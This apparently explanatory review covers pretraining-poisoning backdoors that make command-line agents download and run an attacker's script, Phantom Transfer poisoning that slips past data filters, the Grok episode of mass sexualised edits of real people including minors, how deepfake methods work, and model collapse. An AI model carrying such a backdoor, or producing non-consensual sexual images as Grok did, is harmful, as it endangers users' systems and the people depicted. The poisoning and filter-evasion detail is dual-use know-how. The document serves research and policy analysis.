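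These attacks change what a chatbot writes, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to change what an agent does. Their attacker can add text to the pretraining corpus but has no access to the later stages of training. The backdoor makes a command-line agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so they can change the damage long after training has ended.

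The researchers used two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations imitate transcripts in which the trigger appears in the user's message and the assistant replies with the harmful command. An attacker can't know how the developer will mark the turns of a conversation, so the researchers used 32 public formats and left out the one their own agent would use. Declarations look like ordinary technical documents and state as fact that the command goes with the trigger. A language model wrote the documents on thousands of topics and in many styles, so that the trained models would learn the rule rather than a particular wording.

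They also used two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters, which almost never occurs by accident, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The second was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. That company's computers are likely to have many such paths, so an employee could set off the backdoor with a routine request.

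Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could grade. They used three random seeds for each combination of size, trigger and poison design. To test each model, they gave it about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each.

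The table gives the average results for declarations. The four middle columns show Pass@32, the percentage of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained the harmful command. The last column shows the percentage of single answers that contained it.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Single answers, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
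| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger, and the later stages changed it little. After pretraining, a model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so it seldom produces the command. Fine-tuning trains it on that format, and the association from the poisoned data then shows up in its answers.

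Demonstrations worked much less well. At 4 billion parameters, their final Pass@32 was 3.2% for the ordinary path and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a planted pattern of conversation, whereas training in terminal use does not correct a planted fact. This makes filtering the data more difficult, because the more effective documents look like normal prose and are harder to spot than fake transcripts.

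### What Pass@32 measures

Pass@32 is a suitable measure when an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. It can be high even when the rate per answer is low. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of containing the command, the chance that all 32 are harmless is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 81%.

The formula overstates the danger when some requests are much more likely than others to produce the command. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter models produced it in 1.8% of single answers. If every request had carried the same risk, Pass@32 would have been about 44%, but the measured rate was 10.5%. The harmful answers were concentrated in certain requests and training runs, so an attacker would often gain little by repeating the same request.

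Hu and colleagues counted commands that the model wrote, but they did not run them. A second language model judged that 98.5% of the commands sampled from the ordinary-path tests and 93.7% of those sampled from the rare-string tests would have downloaded and run the script.

### Clean prompts

Models trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. Their general abilities were also intact. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

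Ordinary paths also worked when they had appeared in no poisoned document. After fine-tuning, the largest models had a Pass@32 of 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths that had appeared in poisoned documents. The models had evidently learned to react to the kind of path rather than to a memorized list.

Part of the gap between the two triggers probably comes from the test requests. Those with a company path asked for help setting up software, and downloading and running a script is a normal answer to such a request. The rare string came with unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. They report no test of the poisoned models on setup requests with some other path, so it is unclear how much the company's name mattered compared with the setup request.

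### Comparison with 250 documents

A 0.1% share of this corpus is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. That is about 240 times the amount of text in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models write gibberish.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. At 0.0005%, it came to 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on it produced the command at least once for 1.4% of requests with the rare string, and in 0.07% of individual answers. Another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so one run at each level isn't enough to establish how the effect changes with the amount of poison. With 250 of the short documents, the backdoor did not appear after post-training in any of five runs.

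This result is consistent with the earlier finding. The 250 short documents held only about an eighth as much text as the 250 long ones. The task was also harder, because the agent had to reproduce a particular command and web address after three more stages of training, whereas a gibberish backdoor can succeed with any nonsense. Still, the earlier finding doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

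The main experiment also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more. All three model sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so neither the number nor the share varied between them.

### Would larger models be more vulnerable?

Hu and colleagues expect the weakness to be at least as severe in frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, but they say this needs confirming. With declarations, average success rose with each increase in model size for both triggers. For the ordinary path, the worst 4-billion-parameter run (87.9%) beat the best 1.7-billion-parameter run (83.5%).

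The rest of the evidence is weaker. Among the smaller models, one 0.6-billion-parameter run reached 30.6%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter run reached only 24.4%. With the rare string, the range of results for the middle size overlapped the ranges for both the smallest and the largest. The smallest model was also trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25, so the effect of size is confounded with the amount of training relative to size.

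In some additional runs, each model was trained on a corpus proportional to its size. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, Pass@32 after all the training was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned share fell from 0.07% to 0.01% across these runs, but neither that decline nor model size explains the middle model's higher rate. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

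Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for another kind of poison. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. When this text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, it shifted every model's preferences by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The larger models had seen more poisoned text because their corpora were bigger. Fine-tuning may remove a general preference more easily than a command tied to a trigger, so both studies can be right. Zhang and colleagues had found that larger models were more prone to leaking their instructions, but they found no clear pattern by model size in their other attacks.

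Three model sizes covering a sevenfold range are thus weak evidence for a forecast about frontier models, and the difference in the amount of training data makes the forecast even less certain. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of the length used here. The attack would be far more practical if 500,000 documents were still enough, but Hu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether they would be.

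### What data filters remove

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its filters had run, and so assumed that the poisoned documents would have passed them. Graf and colleagues measured how likely that is for comments on other people's websites, by inserting short questions and answers into copies of crawled pages. Only 3.4% of pages had comments. The inserted comment survived plain-text extraction in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for quality and language. Together, these rates mean that an inserted comment would reach the corpus from about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who chose pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, and nearly 400 million to get 500,000.

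The filters discarded most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison, since pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the biased claims kept their meaning. Hu and colleagues' declarations are also claims in plain prose, which suggests that many might survive rewriting, though nobody has reported testing this.

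Code filters have a similar weakness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected output from the Poison Fountain service and found errors in 66.5% of the code documents they checked by hand. A public filtering pipeline accepted 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, because the pipeline checks the code's form, not its correctness. Some of the service's output has reached Common Crawl, but that doesn't show it has harmed a model.

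Filtering can fail even when the filter is built for the particular attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed this with poisoned fine-tuning data in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to admire a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 general requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, but "student" models trained on them still took on the teacher's preference. The main tests used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B as students. Unlike earlier attacks of this kind, this one worked even when the teacher and student came from different model families.

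Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defences, one of which is a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random. The others include:

- looking for unusual word frequencies, with or without a clean version of the dataset for comparison;
- asking a language model to find suspicious samples, with or without a full description of the attack;
- having another model paraphrase every answer;
- four statistical methods that look for odd samples in a numerical representation of the text;
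- a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison.

The word counts and the language-model judges found less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. On cruder attacks, both methods caught every sample containing an inserted trigger word, and a fully informed judge caught every sample in two datasets that hid information in a code. Phantom Transfer seems to work through slight habits of wording spread over thousands of answers, few of which look suspicious alone.

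Filtering therefore changed the outcome little. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers about its favourite religion after random deletion, compared with 66% after filtering by the informed judge. Paraphrasing reduced this to 44%, and it cut GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. But paraphrasing was unreliable, as the same model's mentions of the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. The researchers tried the statistical methods and the classifier only on GPT-4.1 Mini. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin and left the other three at 34% to 56%. However, it was a weak detector, with about 30% accuracy on a five-way choice where guessing would give 20%.

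These results don't carry over directly to a web crawl. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A realistic attacker would supply a whole fine-tuning dataset rather than post pages and hope a crawler finds them. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether people reading the data would notice anything.

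Questioning the finished model helped more than filtering. Direct questions about the models' preferences led a judge model to flag a problem in every test of the simple attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well on a version with a backdoor, where the preference appeared only after a trigger.

A defender has more to look for with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, because the poisoned documents all teach the same command. Searching for an obscure web address that recurs in commands might find them. Hu and colleagues tested no filters and had more confidence in checking the agent's actions before they take effect. They suggest running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Confirmation may be the weakest of these against the ordinary path, because a user who has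 just asked for help setting up software could easily approve a command that downloads a setup script.

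## The Grok image-editing episode and how deepfakes are made

A deepfake usually comes from a model that is working as built, not one that has been poisoned to do something its developer never intended. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request that mentioned Grok, and Grok would post an altered version in the same thread. The user needed no skill or special software. Other services already made such images, but X also supplied the source photographs and an audience.

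Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

Most of the people pictured were probably not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model, which Bouchaud used to describe the images, recognised a public figure in only 6% of them. It detected people wearing underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 pictures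 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. Many of the teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, and other users then replied with sexual requests.

### How many images

The two best-known totals are based on different samples and definitions. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

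The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, included men and children in its count. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. With a sample this large, chance would move the total by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less certain because the sample contained just 101 sexualised images of them. The Center scaled these up to 23,338, but chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000.

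The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling error. It counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Center did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits, how many of the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented, The Independent reports.

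Later accounts dropped these limits. The OECD's incident database describes about 3 million "non-consensual" images in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes at least 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. But the Center's figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and its category of sexualised images is not the legal definition of abuse material. A great many of the pictures were plainly abusive, but nobody has counted how many were made without consent.

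### What xAI changed

X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January (The Independent gives the 9th). On the 14th it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. In countries where such images are illegal, it also blocked users from generating them with the version of Grok built into X.

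These restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that, after the announcement, Guardian reporters gave the app photographs of clothed women and got back short videos of them undressing, which they could then post on X. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that those people had not consented. Conger and colleagues found that the public account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

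X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

### What regulators did

The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded explanations in early January. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and the Commission ordered X to keep all its records about the chatbot until the end of the year, as 444's *Az Európai Bizottság is kiakadt Elon Musk Grokján* (2026) reported. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026) confirms that it opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ireland's data protection authority later opened an inquiry into X.

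Ofcom has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to remove. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom was still considering whether X had broken the law and had not issued a provisional view, which comes before a final decision. It had also been unable to investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Even so, around the time the investigation opened, xAI blocked that service from generating images of real people in revealing clothes after discussions with Ofcom. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, later stopped users in Britain from generating or viewing pornography with the service.

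Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is also formally investigating Grok. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing at the end of October.

The Commission's investigation was still open in early December. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product.

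Victims have also gone to court. In June 2026, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, filed a High Court claim accusing xAI of breaching data protection law and misusing private information (Computer Weekly, *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). She argues that the images resulted from xAI's design choices. In July, xAI sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was also defending suits claiming that xAI was responsible.

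### How the generation methods work

Grok's users needed one photograph of their target. Older methods needed far more, which limited the number of possible victims.

The face-swapping technique that gave deepfakes their name in 2017 uses two kinds of network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers. The maker trains one shared encoder with two decoders, one that rebuilds only an actor's face, for example, and one that rebuilds only the victim's. Because both decoders rely on the same encoder, it learns to record what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as gaze direction, expression and lighting, while each decoder learns the details of one face. The maker then encodes a frame of the actor and rebuilds it with the victim's decoder, which produces the victim's face with the actor's expression. This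 requires hundreds or thousands of pictures of the victim from many angles, usually video frames, and new training for each victim.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training looks for

min over G of max over D of E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))],

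where x is a real image and E denotes an average. If the discriminator gives a real photograph a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the sum is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. If it can do no better than 0.5 for both, the sum falls to about −1.39. The discriminator adjusts itself to raise the sum and the generator to lower it, so the generated images become harder to tell from real ones.

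A plain GAN makes faces of people who don't exist. To imitate a real person, designers add a face recognition network, which turns a photograph into numbers that identify the face. The generator receives these numbers as an extra input and is penalised during training when the face it produces has a different identity. After training on pictures of many other people, it can put a new person's face into a scene using a single photograph of that person, without further training.

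Diffusion models start from noise. In training, the model sees pictures that have been mixed with random noise according to

x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × z,

where x_0 is the original picture, z is the noise, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the picture disappears. The network learns to estimate z from x_t. Take a pixel with a value of 0.8, an a_t of 0.25 and a noise value of −0.3. The noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.3, or about 0.14. A perfect estimate of the noise would let the model reverse the sum and recover 0.8. Real estimates are rough, so the model removes the noise in many small steps, and a written description steers each step.

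To edit a photograph, the model can add only some of the noise, so that the pose and background survive, and then remove it under a new description. It can also regenerate only one region, or use the original photograph as a second input throughout. These methods require only one picture of the victim, and only during the edit. When such a model removes clothing, it generates the body underneath from what it learned about other people's bodies. Grok may work differently. In 2024 xAI described its image model as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

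An image-editing model given one photograph has to infer what the person looks like from other angles. Fine-tuning a diffusion model on a few photographs of the same person, often fewer than ten, leaves less to infer. The training links the face to a rarely used word, and users can then put that word in a prompt to generate images of the person in any scene they describe. The maker can often save the changes to the model in a small separate file and share it with people who have never seen the photographs.

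Voice cloning resembles the GAN method for faces. One network, trained on thousands of speakers, turns a recording into numbers that describe a voice (its pitch, timbre and accent). Another uses those numbers and written text to produce speech. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported a recognisable imitation from three seconds of speech.

| Method | What it needs from the victim | When it uses the victim's likeness |
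|---|---|---|
| Face swap with a shared encoder | Hundreds or thousands of pictures | The maker trains a new model on them |
| Face swap with a trained GAN | One photograph | As an input to a finished model |
| Diffusion editing | One photograph | As an input to a finished model |
| Fine-tuning a diffusion model | A few photographs | The maker trains an existing model further |
| Voice cloning | A few seconds of speech | As an input to a finished model |

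### Why protecting the training data doesn't prevent this

In three of these methods, the victim's picture or voice reaches the model only after training. Differential privacy covers only training records, so a model could perfectly protect the privacy of everyone in its training data and still edit a stranger's photo to remove their clothes.

The other two methods do use the victim's photographs as training data. But the person making the deepfake runs the training and has no reason to choose a training technique that would blur the likeness they want.

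Training data matters more for celebrities, because a generator may have learned a famous face from thousands of captioned pictures and be able to draw it from the name alone. Models also sometimes memorise individual photographs, and differentially private training can reduce this. A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data so that the model is bad at producing them. This could protect even people whose pictures the developer never had, though anyone with a copy of the model might restore the ability by fine-tuning.

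Otherwise a defence has to work when someone uses the model or afterwards. The developer can refuse requests, as X eventually did for Grok's public account. People can alter their photographs before posting them so that image-editing models fail to edit them. Platforms can use detectors to find the deepfakes that get made.

### What the counts of deepfakes measure

The images in the X episode are unusually easy to count because a single account posted them all in public. Elsewhere, people make deepfakes in private, and the available figures come from incident trackers, detection companies and governments, which count different things.

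An incident tracker counts events, mostly ones that reached the news. The OECD's database lists the roughly 3 million Grok images as one incident, and a single fake picture of a pupil could also count as one if a newspaper covered it. A rising total therefore means that more events have attracted attention, and it could rise even while the number of images fell.

Copyleaks, which sells detection software, found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream of Grok pictures it watched on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, or 112 a minute, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's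 estimate works out at 190 a minute. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Copyleaks called its figure conservative, tried to count only non-consensual images, and took it from the day the surge began.

A company's count of detected fakes also grows with its business. If 1% of the files it checks are fake, it will find 10,000 fakes in a year when customers send it a million files and 30,000 in the next if they send three million. The company could truthfully announce that detections had tripled, even though the share of fakes had stayed the same.

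Government figures are often harder to trace to a count. Early in 2025, the British government forecast that people would share 8 million deepfakes that year, up from 500,000 in 2023. The Center's estimate for Grok is more than a third of that annual total in 11 days on one platform, which suggests that the forecast was far too low or that it covered something narrower than every sexualised edit. The European Parliament instead gives percentages. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports its statement that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. These percentages can't show growth, because they can stay the same while the total changes.

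Reports can rise for reasons unrelated to production. A scandal may prompt victims to come forward, a new law may create a complaints channel, or a better detector may find fakes that already existed. Production can also rise without more reports. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a board on the forum 4chan where people request sexual fakes, says earlier research overlooked victims who aren't celebrities because they are scattered, their images don't circulate widely, and the public pays little attention to them. Researchers also depend on platforms for access. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh reports the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's claim that X blocked its research into sexualised images, and adds that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

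The restrictions of January 2026 applied to Grok's public account, whose posts researchers could collect. At first, people could still make sexual images in the app, where researchers couldn't see them, so a fall in the count of public images would not have shown how much total production had fallen.

The best evidence of growth therefore covers only Grok, whose public output of images of all kinds rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. Grok produced an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The two totals aren't equivalent, because a video takes more work than a still image. Still, Grok's figures show how much production can grow when a large platform makes editing easy, though they don't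 establish a worldwide trend.

### Laws on intimate deepfakes

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act covers publication and threats to publish, so it does not criminalise making a fake and keeping it private. It defines an intimate image by nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, which would probably exclude many of Grok's bikini pictures. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who made the images, passed the Senate unanimously in January 2026 and then went to the House of Representatives.

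Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the provision on consent, which applies both to putting such a system on the market and to using one. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

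A ban on only purpose-built "nudifier" apps would have missed Grok, a general chatbot. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the agreed text also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. This puts a duty on the developer at the point where most deepfakes are made. But the phrase "intimate parts" leaves unclear whether the ban covers pictures of people in ordinary bikinis, which made up much of what the Center counted. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until January 2027.

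National authorities and the Commission's AI Office are responsible for enforcing the EU ban. On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed the regulators meant to act against these sites, and another 11 countries had made only temporary appointments.

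## Training generative models on generated content

Generated text and images, including deepfakes, end up on the web pages from which developers collect training data. A model trained on the output of earlier models copies their errors and adds its own. If this happens repeatedly, each model can be worse than the one before, which researchers call model collapse. It can happen without anyone intending it, and deepfakes contribute no more to it than harmless generated images do.

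### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiments, published in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They repeated the procedure, showed examples of the output up to the ninth generation, and ran each experiment five times.

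In one version, the later models were trained on none of the original text. They still learned part of the task, but they predicted real Wikipedia text less well than the first model. The paper gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other version, every new generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

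Rare content disappeared first. Shumailov and colleagues call this early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data. They scored the generated text with the first model, which was trained on real text. With each generation, more of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, but a small part consisted of sequences it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

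Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the loss. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it leaves out rare wording even when the model has learned it. Repetition in the output was not the whole explanation, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised the models for it.

### Why variety shrinks

Collapse can happen even when every model fits its training data perfectly, because each dataset is a finite sample. Suppose a word makes up 0.3% of a text and a model generates 1,000 words. The word would appear three times on average, but there is a 5% chance that it won't appear at all. If it doesn't, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model generates it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred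 in the original text.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, shows the same effect in numbers. Take n samples x_1 to x_n from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean m and variance w that make these samples most probable, which are

m = (1/n) × Σ x_i and w = (1/n) × Σ (x_i − m)².

The fitted mean m lies closer to the samples than the true mean μ does, so the spread around it is too small. The exact relation is

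Σ (x_i − m)² = Σ (x_i − μ)² − n(m − μ)².

On average, the first sum on the right equals nv. The average of n samples has a variance of v/n, so the last term equals n × v/n, or v. The expected fitted variance is therefore (nv − v)/n, which is (1 − 1/n)v. Drawing n new samples from the fitted curve and fitting again multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after k rounds it is

(1 − 1/n)^k × v.

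With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Statisticians often estimate variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the expected variance correct in every round, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96%. Most sequences therefore shrink, while a few grow very large and keep the average from falling. Maximum-likelihood fits, which divide by n, are skewed in the same way. Their expected variance after 100 rounds is 37% of the original, but the median is about 13%.

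This kind of collapse is slow when samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* puts the time at roughly n rounds when each model is trained on n samples, and a developer with billions of documents will never train billions of successive models. Errors that more data doesn't remove can build up much faster. Neural networks make such errors because they can't represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

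### Replacing data and adding to it

The derivation assumes that each model learns only from the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with a procedure that adds each new batch of generated data to everything collected before, including the original. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the earlier data, the models' error on the original kind of story rose with every round. When generated stories joined the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment was not human writing.)

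Adding data also gives the later models more to learn from, so the researchers tested whether this explained the difference by letting a purely generated dataset grow at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Error also rose faster when the researchers made the models' word choice less random, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

They explained the pattern with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round generates T new data points with random noise of variance s². If the new data replaces the old, the expected error of the n-th model is

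s²d/(T − d − 1) × n,

because each round adds a full dose of new noise to what came before. If the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, and the squared error by 1/i². The expected error is then

s²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With the growing but purely generated dataset, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum has no upper limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

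| Round | Generated data replaces old data | Generated data only, growing dataset | Generated data added to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The two papers' findings are consistent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw collapse whenever they discarded the real data, and Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor damage when they kept a tenth of it. But the two groups use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse in their sense and still lose rare content.

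That happened in their experiment with a variational autoencoder, an image generator that compresses pictures into a few numbers and draws new pictures from such numbers. They trained it on 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, it ended up drawing essentially one face. With accumulation, the error rose far more slowly, and the generator kept broad differences such as gender but stopped drawing details such as glasses.

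Accumulation describes web-scraped training data better than replacement does. Publishing a generated page doesn't delete older ones, and developers can keep their old crawls. Their datasets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. People keep writing new text, whereas the accumulation experiments added no new real data after the first round. Training only on recent pages would be closer to replacement, but those pages would still include plenty of human writing.

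### How much of the web is generated

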